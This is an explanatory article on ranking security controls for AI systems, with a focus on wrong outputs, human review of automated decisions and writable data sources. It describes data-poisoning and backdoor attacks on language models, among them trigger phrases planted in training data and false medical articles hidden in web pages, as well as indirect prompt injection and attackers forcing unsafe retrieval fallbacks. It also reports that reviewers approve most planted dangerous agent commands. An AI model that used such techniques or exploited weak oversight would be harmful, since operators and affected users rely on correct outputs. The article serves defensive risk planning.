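# Ranking security controls for AI systems by automated decisions, data sources and harm from wrong outputs

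## What does it mean to rank controls by what an AI system decides?

Ranking controls by what an AI system decides means giving priority to those that most reduce the harm from wrong outputs. Wrong outputs are incorrect predictions, texts or actions that the system delivers in the normal way, with or without an intruder on the server. A control is any measure that prevents, limits, detects or repairs a security failure, such as a password rule, a backup, a ceiling on refunds or a second signature. Organisations use AI systems to filter mail, score loan applications, answer customers and, increasingly, carry out tasks through other software. Securing such a system takes many controls, and no team can put them all in place at once, so somebody has to choose an order. Another familiar order gives priority to controls that keep intruders out and the service running.

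### Threat models

Security engineers do this kind of planning with a threat model, a structured account of what an organisation wants to protect, what can go wrong, how bad it would be and what the organisation will do about it. Many threat models follow four questions that the security consultant Adam Shostack refined between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) has the team first ask "What are we working on?", then what can go wrong, what it will do about each problem and, finally, whether it did a good job.

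The questions are deliberately worded loosely. Asking what the team is working on produces a shared picture of the system, often a data flow diagram, which shows what information passes from one component to another. Asking what can go wrong lets an executive and an engineer answer in their own terms. "What are we going to do about it?" allows a team to mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to somebody else. For example, a company that collects pictures of identity cards at sign-up and never looks at them again might stop collecting them. The last question covers whether the work was both effective and efficient; the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* has a more modest version, with the phrase "good enough job".

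The four questions don't say in what order to do the work. Shostack remarks that teams who discover risks late have fewer choices and tend to argue about priorities. A ranking rule is meant to settle some of that argument in advance.

To find out what can go wrong, many teams work through a checklist called STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, set out for Microsoft's product teams. Microsoft still builds its threat modelling tool around the same six types:

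- Spoofing: using another person's identity, for example with a stolen password.
- Tampering: maliciously changing data, either in storage or on its way across a network.
- Repudiation: doing something and then denying it, when nobody can prove otherwise.
- Information disclosure: exposing information to people who should not see it.
- Denial of service: making a system unavailable or unusable for its rightful users.
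- Elevation of privilege: gaining more power over a system than one ought to have.

Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on system resources. Their examples of tampering include data that faulty code corrupts by accident. The resources they had in mind were files, registry keys and data sent over a network. Microsoft now tells teams to also count the correctness of a model's responses and the integrity of an agent's actions as assets.

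### Server state and output are separate facts

The six threats concern three properties that security work tries to preserve. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access to information and its disclosure, integrity as guarding against its improper modification or destruction, and availability as ensuring timely and reliable access to it. NIST grades the loss of each property separately, as low for a limited adverse effect, moderate for a serious one, and high for a severe or catastrophic one. An agency can therefore already record that it could tolerate an outage but not altered data.

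Defining integrity only as protection from improper modification leaves out some wrong outputs. Suppose a lender's model was trained on income data that is ten years out of date and now rejects applicants it should accept. The rejections are wrong even though nobody has improperly modified anything. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, addresses outputs more directly. It defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system misperform and produce what the attacker wants. It leaves out ordinary inaccuracy, which is reasonable in a catalogue of attacks, but a ranking by harm must include it because an applicant loses the loan either way. Integrity here therefore has a wider meaning, which is that nobody has improperly changed the data, the model or the outputs, and that people can safely rely on them.

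Server compromise means that an attacker has gained unauthorised control of the machines, accounts or software that run the system. The system's outputs can be right or wrong whether or not this has happened, and a company's spam filter can illustrate all four combinations.

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Server intact** | The filter puts a scam in the junk folder and a bank statement in the inbox. | Spammers have sent the filter so many misleading examples that it now lets their scams through. |
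| **Server compromised** | An intruder copies the company's mail while the filter goes on sorting correctly. | An intruder with an administrator's password edits the filter so that his own mail always passes. |

Attacks that fit the top right-hand cell have happened. Vassilev and colleagues describe several campaigns around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail service, hoping to distort its spam classifier and then get other malicious mail past it. In another incident, somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, to make the VirusTotal threat intelligence service misclassify that family. These are cases of data poisoning, which means planting or altering data so that a model that learns from it, or looks things up in it, behaves as the attacker wants. The attackers used channels already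 open to them and relied on the operators to keep updating their models with whatever came in. Vassilev and colleagues don't report how much malicious mail got through at Gmail, so the case is better evidence of how the attack works than of how much harm it did.

Common monitoring misses wrong outputs from an intact server. An uptime monitor sends the system a request every minute or so and raises an alarm when no reply comes. Intrusion detection looks for logins, programs and network traffic that do not belong. Neither alarm goes off when a wrong output arrives on time, from the right machine, under a valid account. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a guide for Microsoft's security reviews, asks product teams how they would find out about wrong outputs that cause no error reports. Somebody has to compare outputs with the truth, for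 instance by checking a sample by hand or following up complaints. Until then, the detection delay, which is the time between the first wrong output and its discovery, keeps growing. Users notice an outage themselves, but an applicant whom a model wrongly turns down may never learn of the mistake.

"Intact" has to refer to the operator's own machines. Marshall and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on oil futures prices from a well-known, trusted website. An attacker breaks into the website and changes the prices. The company is harmed by the compromise, but it could inspect all its own servers and find nothing.

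### Where an output comes from

In an ordinary program, a developer writes the rules that turn input into output, whereas an AI model's rules come from training on data. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) point out in *Threat Modeling for AI* that developers never edit a model's rules directly, but change the training data and settings instead.

For a predictive model such as a spam filter, training starts from labelled examples, here emails marked as spam or not spam. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are simply a large set of numbers, so as to reduce a measure of its mistakes. Then the operator deploys the model, and it applies the parameters to emails it has never met. If D stands for the training data, θ for the parameters that training derives from D, and x for a new input, the output is

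y = f(x; θ).

An attacker can try to change the system's output y without access to the machine that computes the model f. Writing part of the input x could change y immediately, while writing part of the training data D may change it after the next round of training.

Language models fit the same scheme on a larger scale. Developers first train them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across huge quantities of text, much of it from the internet, then train them further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. In use, x consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and often some documents. Fetching documents at the time of a request and adding them to the input is called retrieval. If a user asks a financial assistant about a company's quarterly income, the system searches a document store for the company's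 results and adds the relevant passages to the input, and the model writes an answer from them. A false passage in the store can therefore produce a false answer even though the model's parameters have not changed.

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. In each round, the model's output names a tool and fills in the details, other software runs the tool, and the result goes into the model's input for the next round. Text on a web page that the agent reads in the first round can therefore affect a payment it makes in the fifth.

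Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of these systems to the fact that data and instructions reach a language model through the same channel. They compare this with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The version that matters most for retrieval and agents is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in content that a model reads while working for someone else. This attack is hard to classify in STRIDE because the owner of a web page is allowed to edit it, so there is no unauthorised change to detect. Elevation of privilege is a better fit, since Kohnfelder and Garg had already used that category for cases where untrusted data runs as code inside a trusted process.

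Testing and investigation are also harder because the same input can give different outputs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the system draws one of them, a step called sampling. If "approve" has a probability of 0.9 and "refuse" 0.1, about one in ten identical requests will be refused. Operators can set a parameter called temperature to zero so that the system always takes the most probable token, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still don't produce identical outputs every time.

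The main remaining cause is the way servers batch requests. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up and orders its sums. The order matters because computers round as they go. If every total is rounded to three significant figures, adding 1,000, 4 and 4 in that order gives 1,000, but adding the two fours first gives 1,010. When two tokens have almost the same score, such a difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output may then differ. Other causes are easier to see. Retrieval may fetch a different document from one day to the next, and a filter that its operator updates continuously will have changed slightly after a week. A single successful test is therefore weak evidence that a rare wrong output will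 not occur, and an investigator who repeats a disputed request may get the right answer and wrongly conclude that nothing happened.

### The three ranking questions

A wrong output hurts someone only if false or hostile content, or a plain error, changes the output, the output takes effect, and the effect is harmful. The ranking questions cover these three steps.

1. Which decisions does the system make without a person? An automated decision is one that takes effect on the system's output before anyone has effectively judged it.
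2. Which data can change the outputs, and who can write that data? A data source is anything whose content can alter an output, from training data and retrieved documents to sensors, tool results and the user's own message.
3. What harm follows when the system delivers a wrong output and somebody, or some other software, uses it?

Each question gives a poor order when used on its own. A shop might have three AI systems. The first summarises public product reviews for a staff newsletter. Anyone on the internet can write those reviews, so a team that looked only at data sources would rank this system near the top, even though nobody acts on the newsletter. The second chooses which photograph to show on each product page. It makes thousands of decisions a day without human review, but a bad choice loses only a few clicks. The third is an agent that reads customers' emails and pays refunds of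 up to €500. It may handle far fewer cases than the photograph chooser, but it should get controls first because a stranger can write what it reads, no person approves the payments, and the money is difficult to recover.

The same questions also help in choosing controls for that agent. A lower refund limit reduces the harm from each wrong payment. An approval step for larger sums takes those decisions away from the agent, provided the approver actually checks the request. Calculating the refund from the order record stops the email from setting the amount. Patching the server does none of these things, though it is useful for other reasons.

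A system can be risky even if the answer to one of the three questions is reassuring. A hospital tool that suggests drug doses from laboratory results may have no data source that an outsider can write to, but a mix-up of units can still produce a dangerous dose. The question of who can write the data therefore has to cover people and devices that introduce errors by accident. The newsletter could also become dangerous if a manager began to withdraw products because of it. The answers apply to a system's present use and need revision when that use changes.

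Ordinary security is still necessary under this ranking. Marshall and colleagues warn that neglecting traditional threats makes attacks on the AI layer easier. An intruder who controls the server can often write to every source and every output at once. In terms of the three questions, server compromise is a particularly broad form of write access, so the controls against it will rank high where compromise is likely.

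The ranking borrows from computer security, safety engineering and banking. Computer security supplies the threat model and the concern with who can change which data. Marshall and colleagues were already asking in 2019 who could contribute to a training set and which of a product's actions could harm customers, and Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds questions about autonomy and human approval. Safety engineers work back from an accident to its causes, whether or not anyone attacked the system. An airspeed sensor that reports the wrong speed is a hazard even though it is switched on and transmitting. Banks manage "model risk" as a separate risk, and have long had to ask what a wrong number costs once someone relies on it. The ranking combines three questions, about automated decisions, data sources and harm from wrong outputs, and the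 order it gives depends heavily on how carefully a team answers them.

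## Which decisions has the system really taken over?

The first ranking question is which decisions the system makes without a person. This is hard to answer from a list of components. A refund agent takes up one line in such a list, but it may pay some customers, refuse others and pass larger claims to a supervisor, with a different amount of human judgement each time. A team that wants to rank controls should therefore list decisions rather than components.

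### Listing decisions

The team can start with effects outside the system by finding out which payments, refusals, messages, deletions, account changes and commands to machines an AI output caused. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, *Automation* (2003), defines automation as a device or system doing independently what a human used to do. AI systems also make decisions that nobody made before, such as giving every customer a fraud score. Descriptions of the old jobs don't mention those decisions, so logs are a better guide.

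For each decision the team records six facts:

- the trigger, meaning the event that starts the decision
- the output used, which may be only a small part of what the model produces, such as an amount or a label
- who can overrule it
- how long that person has
- what happens if nobody acts
- the volume, preferably counted from logs.

Suppose the shop's refund agent also refuses claims, prepares larger refunds and reports suspected fraud. Its entries, with invented figures, might look like this.

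| Decision | Trigger | Output used | Who can overrule it | Time | If nobody acts | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay up to €500 | Customer's email | Amount | Nobody before payment | None | The money goes out | 200 a day |
| Refuse a refund | Customer's email | Refusal letter | A clerk, if the customer complains | No limit | The refusal stands | 60 a day |
| Pay more than €500 | Customer's email | Suggested amount | A supervisor, who must approve | No limit | The customer waits | 10 a day |
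| Close an account for fraud | Third claim in a month | Fraud label | The fraud team | 24 hours | The account closes | 5 a day |

Only the first row looks automated at a glance. The refusals are easy to miss because no money moves, and a clerk sees one only when a customer complains. Account closures have a reviewer, but if the fraud team doesn't work at weekends, the system alone closes every account it flags on a Friday evening. Large refunds are different because the agent can't pay them when the supervisor is absent, so the customer has to wait.

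Review time and case volume need to be considered together. A reviewer with 400 cases in a seven-hour shift has 63 seconds for each. If she needs four minutes to open the order record and compare it with the email, she can properly check at most 105. It is worth doing this calculation before writing "human review" in the list.

### Levels of automation and autonomy

For decades, engineers have graded how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents into risk tiers, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea equipment. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) developed the scale into a general guide to which functions designers should automate, and how far.

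Parasuraman and colleagues divided work into four stages, each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic. For the refund agent, information acquisition is fetching the email and the order record, information analysis is estimating whether the claim is genuine, decision selection is choosing the amount, and action implementation is sending the money.

The ten levels most directly describe how a decision is chosen. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 it acts by itself, and the levels differ in what the person is told afterwards. The computer always informs the person at level 7, does so on request at level 8, decides whether to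 do so at level 9, and ignores the person at level 10.

The stages matter because automating an early one can settle a decision that a person appears to make. Suppose a recruitment tool ranks 800 applications and shows a manager the top 20. The manager chooses freely among the 20, but the tool has already rejected 780 people whose applications she never sees. The decision list should have one entry for the rejections and another for the manager's choice.

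Newer scales deal with agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user, and they name each level after the user's role:

1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
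3. Consultant: the agent leads, but seeks the user's knowledge and preferences along the way.
4. Approver: the user steps in only to clear an obstacle, such as a missing password, or to sign off a consequential action.
5. Observer: the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

In this scheme, designers choose the level independently of the agent's ability. A very capable agent may have to wait for its user before each step, while a simple calculating tool runs all day unsupervised. A recommendation, a default and an unattended action are rated as follows on the two scales.

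| | Example | Parasuraman and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation** | The system suggests a refund of €120 and a clerk makes the payment. | Level 4 for the decision, manual implementation | Level 1 |
| **Default** | The system pays €120 at five o'clock unless a clerk stops it. | Level 6 | Between levels 4 and 5 |
| **Unattended action** | The system pays €120 at once. | Level 7 or higher | Level 5, or level 4 if some payments need sign-off |

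The default fits badly on the newer scale because a level 4 agent waits for sign-off, whereas a default goes ahead even if the user is absent. For ranking, a default is close to an unattended action whenever the clerk is likely to miss the deadline.

A level number also doesn't show whether the person's approval is a meaningful check. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4. They add that a level 4 agent can be about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only a simple approval from the user to produce the same result.

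Autonomy levels from different scales aren't comparable either. One of the scales in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of criteria and benchmarks, puts a system that performs a single automated task at level 1 and a system that performs a range of tasks at level 2. A spam filter would be at level 1 on that scale but near the top of the scale based on user roles, because it sorts mail with nobody watching. Anyone who uses an autonomy level in a risk score should therefore record which scale it came from.

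### Legal tests that look past a nominal reviewer

Lawmakers and courts have had to deal with the same difficulty, since an organisation could otherwise avoid rules on automated decisions by having an employee click a button at the end. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The scope of this right depends largely on how "solely" is interpreted.

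The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this question in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned credit scores. SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but it kept the weighting secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

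The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score is insufficient. The judges were also concerned that applicants would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not owe them an explanation of the logic and the bank generally would not have one. EU law therefore forbids such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

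A commentator on the law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders use the score. The court named no percentage, so the answer might differ for a lender whose staff often depart from the score. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so it is worth checking the wording in force before relying on the test. The judgment gives a company that sells scores a reason to include the decisions its customers make with them in its decision list.

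The White House budget office (OMB) sets another test for US federal agencies. Under its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an AI use is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers such uses whether or not a person oversees the decision. Some uses count as high-impact unless an official documents why they are not. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact uses or stop using the AI. These practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and a chance to appeal.

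That year ended on 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that, of the agencies that responded, some had met the requirements, some had put their uses in a different category, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported that 90 deployed high-impact uses complied. Agencies don't all apply the label in the same way. They reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found substantial variation in how they disclosed the high-impact ones.

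The memorandum still applied in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies on how to read it. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM considers AI that helps evaluate job applicants usually not high-impact. OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result gives the decision its own justification. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool's summaries and recommendations will heavily influence who gets the job, and that agencies could still use it without following the minimum practices.

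OPM's condition is reasonable if the review is independent, and the obvious way to find out is to test the reviewers. But testing and monitoring are among the practices an agency may skip once it decides that a use is not high-impact, so an agency could rely on a review whose quality it has never measured.

The European and American tests can also give different results for the same office. Suppose a loan officer opens every file, reads the reasons and follows the score in 99 cases out of 100. The SCHUFA judgment gives heavy weight to how often she follows the score, while OPM's reading gives more weight to her procedure. Ranking by harm requires knowing how often she would notice a wrong score. Her rate of agreement doesn't establish this, since she may agree so often simply because the score is nearly always right.

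### What an overruling rate can show

Many organisations know what share of outputs their reviewers overrule. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 5% of them wrong, and reviewers overrule 1%. That makes 500 errors and 100 overrulings. Even if every overruled output is wrong, 400 of the 500 errors (80%) pass review. If only half of the overruled outputs are wrong, 450 errors (90%) pass.

More generally, let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, o the share that reviewers overrule, and p the share of overrulings that hit a wrong output. The share of errors that passes is then

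1 − (p × o) / e.

When o is smaller than e, this can never be less than 1 − o/e, however good the reviewers' judgement is.

Without e, we can't judge the quality of the review from an overruling rate of 1%. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the reviewers may have caught every error, but if only 0.2% are wrong, at least four in five of their overrulings were of correct outputs. Reviewers who overrule nothing may be inattentive, or the system may have made no mistakes that month. A high rate isn't reassuring by itself either, because the reviewers might be overruling correct outputs.

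The team has to measure the error rate separately. It can take a random sample of outputs before review and have experienced people decide the same cases without seeing the system's answers. If they find 20 errors in 400 cases, the error rate is about 5%, with a plausible range of 3% to 7%. If reviewers overrule 1% of outputs, they miss at least 67% of errors at the low end of that range and at least 86% at the high end. The estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the decision is largely automated.

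Such an estimate holds for the period the sample came from. An attacker who can write to a data source might push the error rate to 20% for a week, and if reviewers still overruled 1% of outputs, at least 95% of the errors would pass. The attacker would probably also choose wrong outputs that look ordinary. However, a simple count gives a €5 mistake the same weight as a €5,000 one, and reviewers who miss most errors may still catch the expensive ones. Repeating the calculation for the expensive cases alone would show whether they do.

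### Do reviewers catch errors?

Evidence on human oversight was discouraging even before language-model agents became common. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people cannot supervise algorithms as these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable. A common explanation for poor oversight is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly.

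A more recent experiment measured this for approval prompts by planting an error, so that the right answer was known in advance. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

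Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who click quickly.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome because it was announcing an automatic check to replace the prompts. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where destroying a file would have had no consequences for them. A programmer managing her own company's database may well be more careful. But even if she caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, she would still approve most of them.

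The same announcement gives figures from ordinary use, which need more caution. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. But careful users would also approve harmless commands, and Anthropic grants that most of the commands probably are safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, perhaps because they read plans more attentively than commands, or because plans more often miss what they wanted. The planted command is better evidence than either figure because everyone who approved it made a mistake.

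Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. A model graded the sessions. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work people do in each.

### How often people let agents act alone

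Many users have stopped approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code by default required a person to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of how many errors users catch. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody knows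 how many wrong actions users didn't interrupt, so the increase can't show that experienced users catch more of them.

Claude Code is mostly a tool for programmers, so the same researchers also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of cases, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude classified the actions from limited context, which did not include reviews that took place later in a customer's own process. A person could also be involved in some way without exercising effective judgement.

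Suppliers can also change which decisions the system makes. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making automatic checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, but it stayed optional at first for enterprise customers. A second model now checks each action, and the decision returns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If a company on a team plan wrote "a programmer approves each command" in its decision list in July, that entry could have been wrong by September even if the company had changed nothing, unless it had locked the old setting. The entry for who can overrule a decision should therefore come from the current settings and logs, and include the date they were last checked.

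## Which data can change an output, and who can write it?

For each decision on its list, a team next needs to know which data could change the output and who could change that data, on purpose or by mistake.

Teams easily overlook data sources if they treat "the AI" as a single component. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, part of a free security guide with more than 170 contributors, recommends diagramming how data, instructions and actions flow through the whole product. Every dataset, prompt, index and tool in the diagram then gets an owner or supplier who is responsible for it.

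### The sources in the order in which they act

The earliest data sources shape the model before anyone uses it, and the last is the message that starts a request. The times in this table are typical rather than measured, so a team should replace them with its own.

| Source | Who can write to it | When a change reaches outputs | How long it lasts | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone whose web pages the developer collects | Months later, in the next model | The life of the model, unless later training weakens it | One page among billions, which the operator usually can't inspect |
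| Fine-tuning data and user feedback | Staff, contractors, and users who rate answers | After the next training run | Until someone retrains the model or restores an old version | Dataset versions and labellers' names, if anyone keeps them |
| System instructions | The developer's team | At the next release, in every conversation | Until someone corrects the text | Version history |
| Retrieved documents | Their authors, who may be staff, customers or the public | After the next indexing, within minutes or days | Until a correction reaches every copy | Edit history and indexing log |
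| Retrieval index | The indexing software, administrators, and anyone who gets into the database | At the next search | Until someone rebuilds the index | Often only the database's own log |
| Agent memory | The agent, and so the people whose text it reads | When the agent next reads the note | Until someone deletes the note | Memory log, if there is one |
| Tool results and sensors | The owner of the service or web page, and anyone who can reach what a sensor measures | At once | Usually one task | Log of tool calls, but physical interference may leave nothing |
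| User input | The user | At once | One conversation, unless the system saves it | Conversation log |

Changes to sources near the top affect many outputs but take effect slowly, while changes to those near the bottom take effect at once but usually affect a single task. Documents, the index and memory need extra attention because changes to them take effect quickly and last.

The developer's standing instructions, or system instructions, might include a rule never to refund more than the customer paid. Few people can edit these instructions, so a stranger would find them hard to change. But an employee who shortens the text to save money may accidentally delete the rule, and the mistake then affects every conversation. The OWASP AI Exchange advises teams to version the model, prompt, retrieval sources and tools together and to retest after any change, because even a small one can make earlier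 test results worthless.

### Planting behaviour and false facts in training data

Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, so anyone who publishes a page may be writing training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' long-held assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of this text, which for a large model would be an enormous amount. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

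The researchers planted an easily measured behaviour in which the model writes gibberish whenever it meets a trigger phrase and behaves normally otherwise. Each planted document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. They then had the models continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and calculated how improbable the continuations were.

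A hundred documents weren't enough to produce the behaviour reliably in any model. With 250, the trigger worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

A huge training set therefore gives little protection against this kind of attack. But the experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a commercial model approve fraudulent refunds. Writing gibberish after a rare phrase is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also put their documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get pages past the developer's selection, which Anthropic considers the main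 obstacle. Developers train a model further before releasing it, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the planted behaviour survives a realistic version of that training. In a side experiment, the behaviour they planted was switching from English to German, and more training on clean text slowly weakened it.

The same team tested a more dangerous attack during fine-tuning, the later training on example answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed the request. The number of planted examples again mattered most, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would probably have missed the problem.

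Far fewer people can write to fine-tuning data than to the web, but some of them may be strangers, such as the outside contractors that Souly and colleagues mention. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (2024), by nccdavid of the security company NCC Group, adds that users can influence the data by giving good ratings to malicious answers, if the operator trains on those ratings. In an early example, hostile users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive output for everyone else.

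False facts can do harm without a trigger, because they affect people who ask ordinary questions. Alber and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles, and replaced some of the genuine text in The Pile, a public training set, with them. They then trained models on the altered versions. In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, Tangermann quotes their finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. That took 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate.

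TechSpot also reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information when 0.001% of the training data was false. It doesn't give the error rate of an unaltered model, so this figure is weak evidence of the poisoning's effect. The 4.8% increase is better evidence because it is a comparison, but *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that it was measured with adversarial prompts, so it may not apply to ordinary patients' questions. The benchmark results matter more to a team choosing controls. The altered models did about as well as the unaltered ones on five medical benchmarks, so a hospital that relied on those benchmarks would have accepted either model.

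Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than US$100, assuming that the amount of false text must grow with the training set. The result with 250 documents suggests that fewer might be enough, but it may not carry over to false facts, because a false claim about vaccines competes with many true ones in the training data, while a rare trigger phrase has no competition. Either way, the attack is cheap, and the hard part is getting the text collected. NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, describes how an attacker might hide a false article in a web page's code, where ordinary visitors would not see it, and time it to coincide with a known collection date.

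### How documents reach an answer

An attacker who can write to a document store can change a system's outputs without waiting for a new model. The OWASP AI Exchange divides a retrieval system into five stages and lists nine questions for its owner. This table lists each question beside the stage it mostly concerns, with the shop's return policy as the example.

| Stage | What happens to the return policy | What to ask |
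|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | The system collects it from the shop's website, along with support tickets and emails. | Can anyone other than trusted engineers add, edit or influence documents? When someone deletes or restricts a document, do all its copies follow? |
| Indexing | Software cuts it into passages called chunks, turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), and stores the result. | Can anything other than the ingestion software write to the index? Does another company supply the documents, the embedding model or the store? |
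| Retrieval | A customer asks about a late return, and the system fetches the chunks that match best. | Does the search respect each user's access rights? What happens when retrieval or a check fails? |
| Augmentation | The system adds those chunks to the model's input. | Does the system put retrieved data into the model's input at all? |
| Generation | The model writes an answer or settles the refund. | Can someone verify which chunks the answer used? Can retrieved content reach a web page or set off an action? |

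The index needs its own entry in the inventory because somebody can change it without editing a document. An intruder in a misconfigured database could alter the date stored with an old policy to make it seem the latest. The policy page and its edit history would look normal.

Access rights affect whether answers are correct, as well as privacy. A document store often doesn't copy permissions from the documents' original system. If the finance team is drafting a more generous return policy that only the team may read, and the search doesn't enforce that restriction, the agent could start paying refunds under unapproved rules.

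The question about failure is easy to skip because a failed search rarely stops the system. If the document store takes too long to respond, the agent may answer from what the model learned in training and promise 30 days, because many shops allow that, although this shop allows 14. If the access check fails, the system may search every document without a filter or reuse an old stored answer. The OWASP AI Exchange calls this "unsafe fallback" and warns that attackers can cause the failure on purpose, for example to bypass a check on the documents.

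Its advice is to fail closed at each stage, which means stopping rather than continuing without the check. For the shop, refunds would wait until the store is working again, and customers would at least notice the delay. Failing closed also gives an attacker an easy way to stop all refunds, so it makes most sense where a wrong output does more harm than a late one.

### Experiments with planted documents

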